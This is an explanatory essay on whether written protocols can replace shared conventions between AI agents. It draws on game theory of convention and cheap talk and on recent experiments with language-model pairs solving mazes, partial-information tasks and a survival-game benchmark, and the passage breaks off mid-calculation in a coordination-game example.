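# Can Published Protocols Replace Shared Conventions Between AI Agents?

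## What conventions and protocols each do

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps, such as calling tools, editing files and sending messages. When several agents share a task, they need compatible ways of reading messages and choosing who does what. A published document can specify some of these, and the agents rely on habit for the rest. Agents that learned from the same data may share habits that nobody wrote down.

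A protocol is a published rule that specifies which messages the parties may send, in what form and order, and what those messages commit the parties to. Engineers write protocols so that separately built systems can work together without custom integration, which is called interoperability. How much a protocol can achieve depends partly on how much the parties previously relied on habit. Philosophers and economists studied such habits long before AI agents existed.

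### Coordination problems and conventions

In a coordination problem, the parties do well only if their choices fit together, and more than one combination of choices fits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) introduces the idea with two people who want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's and don't care which. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they go to the same restaurant and 0 if they don't. The choices need not be alike. When a phone call drops, one caller should ring back and the other should wait, because if both ring they get a busy signal and if both wait they never talk.

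The philosopher David Lewis built his account of convention on such problems in a book of 1969. It remains "arguably" the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). For Lewis, a regularity in what a population does in some recurring situation is a convention when five things hold and are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end:

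1. Everyone follows the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow it.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone wants the last person to follow it too, provided that all the others do.
5. Some other regularity, incompatible with this one, would have served in the same way had people followed it instead.

Driving on the right meets all five conditions. The fifth makes conventions arbitrary, and the second and fourth make them stable, since a driver who expects others to keep right has good reason to do the same. A convention is therefore one of several equally good ways of acting, which each party follows because it expects the others to.

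Lewis's account leaves open how people coordinate the first time, before there is any regularity to follow. He drew on the economist Thomas Schelling, who had addressed that question in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an option a focal point, meaning one that parties who cannot communicate tend to choose because it stands out. His respondents came from New Haven, Connecticut, and the trains from New Haven end at Grand Central, so people from elsewhere might well have picked another spot. Crawford (2018), in *Experiments on Cognition, Communication, Coordination, and Cooperation in Relationships*, states that players new to a game can reach the same outcome by thought alone only if they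 reason from a commonly understood principle that singles it out.

### What common training can supply

Two agents running on copies of one model (a same-model pair) tend to read a message in the same way when given the same instructions. If most of the dates in their training text put the day first, both may read dates that way, although no developer chose that rule and no document contains it. This is an implicit convention, which the parties follow without having stated it. Agents running on different models (a mixed pair) may share some of these habits too, because their developers use much the same public text. But each developer then trains its model further on its own examples, which can make the habits diverge without anyone noticing.

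It is debatable whether a habit of this kind meets Lewis's definition. In his account, parties conform because they expect others to, whereas two copies of a model may agree only because they are copies. Tyler Burge objected to Lewis in 1975 by imagining an isolated society whose members believe that their language is the only possible one. Burge held that their language is still conventional, since it arose by historical accident and they could have learned a different one with similar effort. By that test, the trained date habit is also a convention. The distinction still matters in practice when a partner doesn't follow the rule, because an agent that conformed out of expectation then has a reason to reconsider, while an agent that only has the habit will carry on until a visible error stops it.

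Similarity between agents doesn't always help them coordinate. In the dropped-call case, two copies of one model with identical inputs will tend to make the same choice, so both will ring or both will wait. They need something to distinguish them, such as a rule that the original caller rings back.

### Five layers that a protocol may fix

Suppose that one agent, which is arranging a delivery, sends another the date 030405. For the delivery to come off, the two must agree on five layers:

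- Delivery: the message arrives, and the sender can find out whether it did.
- Message format: the date stands in a known field and consists of six digits.
- Type of message: the receiver takes it as a request, and not as an offer or a report of something already done.
- Meaning of the content: both take the digits to name the same day.
- Choice of action: the receiver books a van, and does not wait for the sender to book one.

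A protocol may specify any of these layers and leave the others to whatever the parties already share. Checks on the lower layers can miss errors in the upper ones. For example, a message can arrive intact, pass every format check and be recognized by both sides as a request, but the van can still come on the wrong day.

### A date rule that only some agents adopt

The date 030405 is 3 April 2005 if read day first, 4 March 2005 if read month first, and 5 April 2003 if read year first. If 70% of agents read such dates day first and 30% read them month first, two agents picked at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

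Suppose someone then publishes a rule that dates go year first, and a share q of the agents, drawn evenly from both camps, adopts it. The effect depends largely on whether adopters can recognise each other. If they can, they use the new rule among themselves and keep their old habit with everyone else. Two adopters meet with probability q² and always agree, while every other pair still agrees with probability 0.58. Overall agreement is q² + (1 − q²)0.58, which never falls below the original 0.58.

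If adopters cannot recognise each other and so apply the new rule to everyone, an adopter and a non-adopter never agree. When a share q has adopted the rule, agreement is q² + 0.58(1 − q)². It falls from 0.58 as soon as adoption begins, reaches a low of about 0.37 when 37% have adopted, and returns to 0.58 only when about 73% have.

| Share adopting | Year first, adopters recognise each other | Year first, no recognition | Day first, no recognition |
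|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| 80% | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A good rule can do harm while only some agents follow it, unless those agents declare that they do. The declaration can be as simple as a version label on the message, or a four-digit year that nobody can mistake for a day. The same risk arises when a protocol already in use changes version, as the agent protocol A2A has done.

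The last column of the table shows the result of publishing the majority's habit instead of a new rule. Every agent that switches then joins the largest group, so agreement rises from the first adopter on, with no declaration needed. At every intermediate stage, agreement is higher than under the year-first rule with recognition. Year-first dates have their own merits, such as sorting correctly, but a standards body that chooses them over common practice should expect less agreement during the transition.

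### Why an announcement can be enough

Agents that can talk can announce what they intend to do instead of waiting for a rule to spread. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk when they bind nobody and sending them doesn't change anyone's payoffs. One might expect players to ignore these messages.

In a pure coordination problem, the parties have no reason to break an agreement. Suppose one diner says "Luigi's". If the other believes it, their best reply is to go to Luigi's, which gives them a payoff of 1 rather than the 0 they would get at Fabio's. The speaker then does best by going to Luigi's too, so economists call the message self-committing. A speaker who secretly meant to go to Fabio's would gain nothing by saying "Luigi's", so the message is also self-signalling, meaning that the speaker wants it believed only if it is true. An agreement with both properties needs no inspector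 or penalty. But Crawford (1998) points out in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* that there is also an equilibrium in which the speaker babbles and the listener ignores the message. The payoffs don't rule this out, so the diners need a prior understanding that words carry their usual meaning.

Messages may not produce cooperation when agents' interests conflict. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) included a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. In 79% of plays, senders announced that they would cooperate, but only one of those 71 announcements led to both players cooperating. Agents in that position need enforcement, which a shared message format will not provide.

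The Battle of the Sexes, in which both diners want to meet but each prefers a different restaurant, lies between these extremes. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1989), players could say which action they planned before choosing. Without messages, pairs coordinated in 48% of plays, according to Agranov's *Communication in Games* (Crawford's survey, which draws on three papers by the same group, gives 41%). When both players sent a message simultaneously, they coordinated in 55% of plays, and three rounds of such messages raised this to 63%. When only one player could send a message, they coordinated in 95% of plays, almost always at the sender's favourite.

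Players did much worse when both could speak than when only one could. They need to break a tie in this game, and if each names their own favourite, they learn only that they disagree. A rule about who speaks first can therefore be more useful than a richer vocabulary. Joseph Farrell's theory of such talk, which fits these results closely, itself assumes a small protocol in which players take the first compatible pair of announcements as the literal truth and ignore everything else.

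In some games, two-way messages work better than one-way messages. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, used a game in which a safe action always pays 800, while a risky one pays 1,000 to each player if both take it and nothing to a player who takes it alone. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players took the risky action in none of the plays without messages, 53% with one-way messages and 90% with two-way messages. Players in this game need reassurance that the other will take the risk, rather than a way to break a tie, and two-way messages reassure both of them.

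Later studies make that ranking look less firm. Agranov reports that one-way messages have proved highly effective in games of this type, while results for two-way messages vary. In Charness's coordination games, players sent 315 one-way messages announcing the better action, and both players then took it in 282 of those cases. The results seem to depend heavily on small features of the payoffs. Robert Aumann had argued that a listener learns nothing from an announcement if the speaker gains from being believed no matter what the speaker then does. Clark, Kay and Sefton built a game with that feature and allowed two-way messages. Players announced the better action 81% of the time and took it 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages, a far smaller improvement than in the 1992 game.

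The closest laboratory counterpart to a published standard is an experiment by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio. The experimenters publicly suggested one equilibrium to players who could not communicate and were free to ignore the suggestion. When the equilibria were equally good and treated both players alike, coordination rose from 40% to 98%. Coordination on the suggested outcome was only 17–25% when that outcome was inefficient, and 16% when it favoured one player. A public statement alone is therefore nearly enough when the parties do not care which option they settle on, but it does little when they do.

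In a pure coordination game that Wang and Houser studied, free conversation helped because players conveyed both attitudes and intentions. Agranov notes that a restricted format with a place for each did as well as free text, while a format with a single dimension did worse. This is encouraging for people who write message formats, but the evidence comes from one simple game.

The date rule is one of the pure cases, so once everybody uses it, nobody gains by leaving. If agents can't recognize who has adopted it, an adopter agrees with a random partner with probability q, the share of agents that have switched, while an agent that stays with day first agrees with probability 0.7(1 − q). A day-first agent therefore gains by switching only when more than about 41% have already switched. A standard of this kind needs no enforcement, but it may well need help reaching that share.

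All these experiments also hold most of the five layers fixed. Messages arrived, and players either picked a message from the labels of the available actions or wrote in a language they shared, so only the choice of action was in doubt. Agents from different makers can fail at any layer. The high figures above therefore show what announcements achieve when their meaning is clear to the players.

### When messages may fail to arrive

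In theory, even the delivery layer can undo an agreement. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two players who face one of two situations. In the more common one, which has a probability of 1 − p (more than half), both do best by choosing A. In the rarer one, both do best by choosing B. Each player receives M if both choose the right action for the situation. A player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses L, which is larger than M. All other payoffs are zero.

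Only player 1 learns which situation holds. If it is the rare one, her computer automatically sends a message, player 2's computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message fails with a small probability ε, and the exchange stops at the first failure.

Assume that player 1 chooses A in the usual situation. The argument then climbs step by step:

1. Player 2 has received nothing. Either the situation is the usual one (probability 1 − p), or it is the rare one and the first message failed (probability pε). The usual one is far more likely, so he chooses A.
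2. Player 1 knows that the situation is rare, but no confirmation has come. Either her message failed (probability ε), or it arrived and the confirmation failed (probability (1 − ε)ε). Failure of her own message is the likelier explanation, with probability 1/(2 − ε), slightly more than half. Player 2 would then have received nothing and would choose A. Choosing B would therefore cost her L more than half the time and earn her at most M otherwise, so she chooses A.
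3. Player 2 has received one message, and no reply to his confirmation. His comparison has the same form as hers, and he chooses A. The reasoning repeats for every further message.

Both players choose A and miss the better outcome, however many confirmations get through. This holds even when only one message in a hundred fails and the exchange averages about a hundred messages. Both players know that B would be best, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for many levels. Common knowledge would require infinitely many levels, and in this game even a very long finite chain is not enough for the players to choose B.

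Crawford's 2018 review reports that most experimental subjects cannot follow indefinitely repeated steps of this sort, so real people may coordinate where the theory rules it out. The logic is fairly robust, and *Faulty Communication* extends it to more realistic message timing and to more than two players. But it depends on the players holding different information. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players alike, and coordination becomes possible again if messages fail rarely enough.

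The players can also coordinate with fewer messages. Suppose player 1's computer sends a single message and player 2's never confirms it. Player 1 can choose B whenever the situation is rare, and player 2 can choose B whenever the message arrives. Neither gains by deviating as long as (1 − ε)M exceeds εL, and in the rare situation they miscoordinate only with probability ε. The endless confirmations create the doubt they were supposed to remove. The useful step for a protocol designer is to specify where an exchange ends and what each side does if it hears nothing, which ties the delivery layer to the choice of action.

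### The regress objection

A more basic doubt applies to any attempt to replace conventions with written rules. Reading a published rule requires conventions about what its words mean. One could publish those conventions too, but reading that second document would also require conventions.

Philosophers found this problem in theories that traced language to agreement. Bertrand Russell remarked that we can hardly imagine a parliament of "hitherto speechless elders" agreeing to call a cow a cow. W. V. Quine made a related point about logic. If people try to create the rules of inference by stipulation, they must already draw an inference to apply a stipulated rule to a case. If they add a second stipulation to license that inference, they need a third to apply the second, and so on. Lewis's book is partly an answer to Quine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)*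 records that Quine also supervised the dissertation that became the book.

Lewis replied by dropping agreement from the definition. None of his five conditions requires a promise, a meeting or a text. A regularity can start by accident, or because one option stood out, and it lasts because each party expects the others to keep to it, so the regress stops at shared practice. Some experimental evidence supports the idea that meanings can arise this way. Andreas Blume and colleagues gave players abstract symbols and scrambled the labels so that no existing language could help them. Crawford reports in his 1998 survey that informative signalling usually emerged anyway, though more slowly than with a common language and less dependably when the players' interests diverged.

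The reply saves the idea of convention, but it leaves a limit on protocols. A written rule can extend the practices its readers share, but it cannot replace all of them. The limit is tighter at some layers than at others. A program can check whether a date field holds six digits, and two engineers who have never met can run the same check and get the same result. No comparable check establishes that two agents mean the same thing by "urgent" or "finished". Agents built on language models can also read a specification as ordinary text, and how they interpret it then depends partly on the trained habits it was meant to replace.

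## Two agents solving a maze without a fixed format

Agents built on language models can talk to each other before anyone designs a message format, because they already share a natural language. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) measured how well pairs of agents could solve a maze together when nothing about their messages was prescribed except a phrase to announce the end. The researchers chose this setup because they doubted that anyone could write a protocol for every situation in advance, or enforce one on agents with different owners.

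### The maze experiment

Each maze was a 6 × 6 grid with walls in about 30% of the cells, and the shortest route took seven to nine steps on average. Each agent received a map with question marks over roughly half the cells. The two maps together showed the whole maze, so the agents had to exchange information to find a safe route. They moved one step at a time, and both had to agree to each step. The conversation could last at most 50 turns.

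The experiment tested 32 models under three conditions. In the first, one agent saw the complete map. In the second, one agent received both partial maps and had to combine them. In the third, two copies of the model received one partial map each. The researchers also tested pairs of different models, using a smaller selection.

The score was (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance left to the goal from the last valid position. If the shortest route takes 8 steps and a pair stops 2 steps short, it scores (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. Another model extracted the agreed route from the transcript, and a program tested that route under many coordinate schemes and kept the highest score. A pair therefore rarely lost points for choosing an unusual scheme, as long as both agents used the same one.

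With the complete map, half the models solved nearly every maze. About a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two partial maps, and almost all did worse when two copies had to talk to each other. Davidson and colleagues call this last drop the collaboration gap. Two copies of gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.39 and completed only 1% of the mazes, although a single copy could solve such mazes. Two copies of gpt-5 scored 0.99.

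The instruction to hurry may have widened the gap somewhat. Solo agents and pairs were both told that the game was timed and that results went on a leader board, but haste probably hurts pairs more, since partners can also save time by not checking what the other means.

### Row first or column first

In research on human conversation, "grounding" means the steps people take to check that they understand a message the same way. In one of the recorded conversations, two copies of grok-3 skipped these steps.

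The first agent wrote its coordinates as (row, column) without saying so. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which name the same cells in either order, so the opening exchange did not reveal the order it was using. The second agent then used (column, row), so (1,2) meant row 1, column 2 to the first agent and row 2, column 1 to the second. The first agent's map showed a path at row 1, column 2, so it reported (1,2) as open, but the second agent looked up row 2, column 1 on its own map and found a wall. The first agent also reported (2,1) as open, although its map hid that cell, which can only have made the confusion harder to trace.

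As with the delivery date 030405, the agents differed only in how they interpreted the content. Their only shared reference points were the start and goal, which both lay on the diagonal, where this error is invisible. Comparing one off-diagonal cell that appeared on both maps could have exposed it.

Two agents describing cells in a maze can count from 0 or from 1, start at any of four corners, and put the row or the column first, which gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 schemes. Choosing among them is a pure coordination problem, because no scheme is better than the others and the agents only need to use the same one. They could settle this in one sentence. GPT-5 did so by writing cells as "r1c2", which labels the row and the column, and its partner understood. However, the grading program did not recognise the notation and counted those solved mazes as failures. A format that two agents improvise may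 work for them and still be unreadable to anyone who joins later.

### The first message

Which agent spoke first made a large difference. When o3, a strong reasoning model, opened the conversation with the weaker gpt-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77, but they scored only 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini opened. Two copies of o3 scored 0.88.

O3 typically began by describing its whole map with numbered rows and columns, giving its own position, proposing a first step and asking for the missing cells. Gpt-4.1-mini explained what the symbols meant but proposed no coordinate scheme and did not clearly state where it was. When o3 replied to such an opening, it partly copied the style. It still suggested coordinates, but it planned one step at a time and no longer tried to assemble the whole map.

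Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write only the first message before a copy of the weak model replaced it. This substantially raised the scores of gpt-4.1-mini and gemini-2.5-flash-lite. At that point o3 had seen only its own half of the maze, so it could not have given the solution. The researchers attribute the gain to the message setting a coordinate scheme and frame of reference, after which the weaker model mostly had to follow instructions. Bringing in o3 helped less the longer two weak models had already talked.

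This fits the laboratory results on cheap talk, in which a single announcement was often enough for players to coordinate when they didn't care which option won. But o3's message also included half the map and an example of orderly planning. The experiment did not test an opening message that stated only the coordinate scheme, which would show more clearly what a written rule can do.

Grounding was also associated with better results across the wider data. The researchers used language models to label conversations from 53 pairings by whether the agents agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and merged them. A grounding score based on these labels had a correlation of 0.69 with the maze score. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, compared with 0.47 for pairs that moved one step at a time, but planning ahead had no measurable benefit without grounding. The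 analysis controls for model strength, but it is observational, and a moderately strong hidden factor could explain part of the link.

### The collaboration tax

Solving a maze depends heavily on coordinates, so the gap could be specific to mazes. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 32 tasks and 11 models from seven providers. In each task, the two agents again hold different parts of the information. The spatial tasks are mostly route-finding problems, the relational tasks are questions about networks such as family trees, and the constraint tasks include timetables, seating plans and logic puzzles.

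They define the tax on model M in task T as

tax(M, T) = s_solo(M, T) − s_pair(M, T),

where s_solo is the average score of one agent with all the information and s_pair is the average score of two copies with half each. Averaged over the models, the spatial tasks give 0.748 − 0.426 = 0.322, so pairs lost about 43% of what a single agent achieved. The tax was 0.200 on relational tasks and 0.129 on constraint tasks. It fell as models became more capable, and claude-sonnet-4-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro even did slightly better in pairs than alone on the constraint tasks.

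Most of this loss came from having to combine the two partial views through conversation. When one agent received both halves of a spatial task separately, it still scored 0.699, so combining the views accounted for only 0.049 of the total loss of 0.322. Having to do it through conversation accounted for the other 0.273, or 85%. The share was similar for the other two kinds of task.

### Four written clauses

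Sun and colleagues sorted 700 descriptions of failed conversations and identified four stages at which a conversation can go wrong. For each stage, they wrote a clause and added it to both agents' instructions.

- Grounding: an agent makes a claim that neither view supports. In a street-map task, one copy of claude-sonnet-4-5 listed walls at (1,3) and (4,2) when its own map had them at (3,1) and (2,4). Its partner corrected some coordinates but left the walls alone, and the false walls shaped the route. The clause tells agents to cite a source for every value, either their own view or a numbered message from the partner, and to keep assumptions out of the final answer.
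- Querying: an agent fails to ask for what it lacks. Two copies of gpt-4o-mini spent seven turns on a logic puzzle announcing clues one at a time and never asked each other for a specific fact. They got 1 of 12 cells right. The clause makes each agent ask one specific question in its second message and treat the fact as unknown if no answer comes.
- Integration: the agents never put the two views together. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on a single step in a maze and then declared the task finished. The clause requires a summary of the combined information before any final proposal, and tells the partner to reject a proposal that lacks one.
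- Re-derivation: an agent accepts an answer without working through it. In another maze, a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote out a combined map with a wall at (3,4), proposed a route through that cell and ended the task in the same message. The clause forbids ending until the other agent has shown its own recalculation, and a bare "I agree" doesn't count.

Together the clauses recovered 38.3% of the tax (95% confidence interval ±14.1 points). The researchers then removed one clause at a time. The table gives the percentage of the tax that the remaining clauses recovered each time.

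| Clauses in the instructions | All tasks | Spatial | Relational | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 38.3 ± 14.1 | 27.1 | 41.4 | 52.5 |
| Without citing sources | 27.7 ± 15.1 | 37.3 | −2.4 | 45.6 |
| Without the question | 18.4 ± 13.4 | 12.1 | 18.4 | 28.2 |
| Without the combined summary | 36.3 ± 13.5 | 30.3 | 27.5 | 55.2 |
| Without the recalculation | 9.9 ± 13.4 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 29.4 |

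The recalculation clause seems to matter most, because it is the only one whose removal pushes the overall result clearly outside the range for all four clauses. Removing the summary clause made almost no difference overall. The intervals for individual task types are wide, as much as 38 points either way, so the table's finer patterns, such as relational tasks depending on citing sources, need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

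These clauses are a small protocol, since they prescribe which messages the agents must send and when. They leave the content of the messages open, including whether the row comes first. They therefore give agents chances to discover a mismatch but don't prevent one. This can help in situations like the street-map case, where one agent misread its own map and no agreement about coordinates would have helped. The drawback is that the total text grew by 43%, even though conversations fell from an average of 18.2 turns to 15.9.

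There are two reasons to treat the 38% with caution. An appendix reports that the clauses raised the average score from 0.402 to 0.439, about half the 0.079 gain in the main results, possibly because the two figures average over tasks and models differently. Pairs from all 11 models averaged about 0.62, well above the starting score of 0.402, so the tests may also have leaned towards weaker models. The more important limitation for agents from different makers is that Sun and colleagues tested the clauses only on same-model pairs. A clause telling agents to ask questions might help a mixed pair more, because the agents have more to find out, or less, because mixed pairs already ask more questions on spatial and relational tasks.

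### When the format is fixed but the meaning is not

A designer can also restrict each message to a fixed form instead of adding rules to free conversation. Shi, Hussing and colleagues tried this on the same maze task in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026). In one version an agent could send only the action it thought best, and in the other it sent a probability for each possible action.

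They show with a small model why naming an action can be too little. Alice knows two facts, b₁ and b₃, and Bob knows b₂. Each fact is +1 or −1. The probability that action 1 is right, rather than action 0, is

0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose that b₁ = +1, b₂ = −1 and b₃ = +1. The true probability is then 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45, so action 0 is better. If the two exchange probabilities, the conversation runs as follows:

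1. Alice doesn't know b₂, so for her the last two terms average out to zero. She sends 0.70.
2. Bob infers from this that b₁ = +1 and adds his own fact. He sends 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.55.
3. Alice infers from the drop that b₂ = −1. She adds b₃, arrives at 0.45 and picks action 0.

If they exchange only actions, Alice proposes action 1 and Bob, at 0.55, does too. He would have proposed it whatever the value of b₂, so Alice learns nothing from his proposal and they settle on the wrong action. With these weights, this happens in a quarter of cases.

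When Shi and colleagues asked language models to use the richer format and state probabilities in the maze, the results were often no better than with actions alone. The probabilities were poorly calibrated. Among actions given a probability of 0.7, for example, the share that were right was not close to 70%. Correcting the probabilities statistically improved performance for every model tested. Even when the field is filled in correctly, what a partner should conclude from 0.7 depends on how the sender arrived at it, which can differ from model to model.

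### Does a shared model help?

If shared training supplied the missing conventions, pairs of agents using the same model should do well and mixed pairs should do badly. The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect.

Same-model pairs disagreed less than mixed pairs in the labelled maze conversations, with 0.60 times the odds of any disagreement. If a mixed pair disagrees in half its conversations, a comparable same-model pair would disagree in about 38%. Pairs of different models from the same maker had an odds ratio of 0.83, which Davidson and colleagues could not distinguish from no effect. When same-model pairs did disagree, they were about as likely as other pairs to argue about strategy or the meaning of terms (odds ratio 0.97), which shared habits ought to prevent.

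Fewer disagreements didn't lead to clearly better scores. The next table uses the paper's results for four widely used models from four makers. Its last column is the average of the two models' scores when each was paired with a copy of itself.

| Mixed pair | First-named opens | Second-named opens | Average of same-model pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| grok-3-mini, gemini-2.5-flash | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
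| grok-3-mini, claude-sonnet-4 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| grok-3-mini, gpt-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| gemini-2.5-flash, claude-sonnet-4 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| gemini-2.5-flash, gpt-4.1 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| claude-sonnet-4, gpt-4.1 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

Averaged over both speaking orders, mixed pairs score 0.74 and same-model pairs 0.67. Most of that difference comes from claude-sonnet-4, which worked badly with copies of itself. The copies sometimes got stuck confirming a step they had already agreed on, or split up to explore separately, which the grading program counted as failure. Without that model, the averages are 0.75 and 0.74.

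A strong partner can make up for a weak one, however, which raises the scores of mixed pairs. Pairing models of similar strength gives a fairer comparison, and two of the three such pairs scored lower than either model did with its own copy. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.36 and 0.39 with their own copies but 0.30 together. Grok-3 and gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.41 and 0.39 with their own copies but 0.29 together, and only 0.16 when gpt-4.1-mini went first. Claude-sonnet-4 and gpt-4.1 showed the opposite pattern. Sharing a model may therefore help weaker agents a little, but three pairings are too few to be sure.

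Sun and colleagues also found that mixed pairs scored above the midpoint between the scores each model got when paired with itself. They paired the weak gpt-4.1-nano with three strong models. The pair with claude-sonnet-4-5 scored 0.73, well above the midpoint of 0.61, and the results with gpt-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were similar. Gpt-5 comes from the same maker as gpt-4.1-nano, but the researchers found no detectable difference between that same-family pair and the two cross-family pairs. With only one same-family pair, they were unlikely to detect anything but a very large effect.

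A simple calculation suggests that sharing a model may matter so little because each model is itself inconsistent. Suppose one model writes the row first with probability p, another does so with probability q, and each agent chooses independently. Two copies of the first model agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and a mixed pair agrees with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The average for the two same-model pairs is higher than the mixed pair's probability by (p − q)². If p is 0.9 and q is 0.7, the same-model pairs agree 82% and 58% of the time, or 70% on average, and the mixed pair agrees 66% of the time. Most of the failures in both kinds of pair come from inconsistency within each model, and the difference between the models adds only 4 percentage points. These numbers are only an illustration, since real agents read each other's messages and adapt. But the training text of any large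 model surely contains both coordinate orders, and a copy can use either one depending on its map and instructions.

Copies of a model therefore don't always share the conventions they need. They share tendencies, which often include several incompatible conventions for the same thing. A written rule can be useful even between two copies of one model, and a one-sentence rule might have prevented the failure between the two copies of grok-3.

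### Mixed teams in a longer game

The clearest evidence against mixing comes from ALEM, a June 2026 benchmark built on a survival game (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*). Teams of three agents explore, gather materials, make tools and fight. Some targets require two or three agents to act at the same moment, and others require one agent to finish, within a few steps, what another began. The benchmark scores these coordination tasks and ordinary progress separately, each as a percentage of the maximum.

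The researchers ran six mixed teams on the hardest setting and compared each with its three models' average score in same-model teams. All six scored lower on coordination. The average drop was 3.3 percentage points, about a third of the baseline of a little under 10 points. Ordinary progress rose by an average of 1.1 points. The only team with all its models from one family, Google's Gemma 4, had the smallest drop in coordination, at 1.3 points.

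Tessera and colleagues suggest that mismatched conventions could explain these losses, but unequal ability could too. If a target needs all three agents at once, the weakest one limits the team, and the result can fall below the average even when the agents understand one another. Roles also mattered. One team scored 5.0 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the warrior and 8.6 after the three models swapped roles, against a baseline of 11.9. The researchers treat the results from six teams as initial evidence.

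Their other tests used same-model teams. Without messages, Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 5.3 and Gemma-4-31B's fell from 8.8 to 3.8, while ordinary progress changed much less. Agents with identical training still needed messages to coordinate well. Some of the loss must come from facts that only one agent could see, but many messages settled questions that a convention might have covered, such as who should act and when. About 36% of Gemini's messages dealt with timing, compared with 22% of Gemma's.

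Written information mattered at least as much. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.7 on coordination when its instructions contained only the rules of the original game, and 8.8 when they also explained the coordination rules and the game marked what each target required. These additions described the environment rather than a convention among agents, so the result is little evidence about message standards. It does show how much a team of agents running the same model can depend on written requirements for a joint task.

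Many of the models in these experiments are now old. Those in the maze study, including o3, gpt-4.1, grok-3 and claude-sonnet-4, all date from 2025 or earlier. Sun and colleagues included the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but also gpt-4o-mini and Phi-4, and they used gpt-4.1-nano as the weak partner in every mixed pair. The original task is probably easy for current models, since gpt-5 did almost as well in pairs as alone, even on 10 × 10 mazes. The survival game used models from early 2026, such as GPT-5.4, which came second of 13 on ordinary progress in the hardest setting but scored only 4.2% on coordination.

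## An agreed written principle for choosing without communication

Agents from different developers will sometimes meet in situations that no protocol covers, without a chance to talk first. Developers can prepare for this by agreeing on a short text about how to choose when there is no common rule, and putting it in every agent's instructions. The text has to work without any conversation between the agents, unlike the four clauses that reduced the collaboration tax, which worked by improving a conversation.

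### Zero-shot coordination

In zero-shot coordination, separately developed agents must act together the first time they meet. Their developers may agree beforehand on a general method for building the agents, but not on how the agents will act in a particular game.

Most research on the problem concerns agents that learn a game by playing it many times. Developers usually train them in self-play, which pairs an agent with itself, and the agent often ends up with an arbitrary code that no outsider knows. Cross-play exposes such codes, because it pairs agents produced independently of each other. In a two-player game, the cross-play score of agents i and j averages the two ways of assigning the roles:

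XP(i, j) = ½ [J(i first, j second) + J(j first, i second)],

where J is the pair's average payoff. If agents score much higher in self-play than in cross-play, they depend on conventions that strangers don't share.

Other-Play, a method from 2020, changes the training so that an agent cannot favour one of several conventions that are mirror images of each other. Developers who all adopt it should get compatible agents, provided that small differences between their programs don't matter. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested that condition in a cooperative game called Yokai. They built 22 versions of the method, differing in details such as the type of neural network, and trained eight agents with each. Eleven versions produced agents that played well enough in self-play to compare. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 in cross-play, and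 agents from different versions averaged 4.85. Agreeing on the method was therefore enough for compatibility, at least for this method in this game. But one team wrote all the versions, so the test gives little evidence about what happens when separate teams read the same description differently.

Language models can play a game from a description without training for it, so their agreed method can be a paragraph of text. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tried this on a set of small games.

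### The Cat and Dog game

Their main example is a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees an animal, which is either a cat or a dog, and Bob sits behind a wall. Alice moves first and can do one of four things:

- End the game, which pays 1.
- Remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, which costs 5.
- Turn on a light on Bob's side, which is free.
- Leave the light off, which is also free.

Bob then names the animal or declines to guess. The pair receives a joint payoff of 10 if he guesses correctly, -10 if he guesses wrong, and 0.5 if he declines.

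If Alice removes the wall, the pair is sure of −5 + 10 = 5. The light can earn the full 10, but only if both players take it to mean the same animal, and nothing in the rules favours either reading. Suppose that Bob always acts on the signal and reads it correctly with probability p. The signal is then worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

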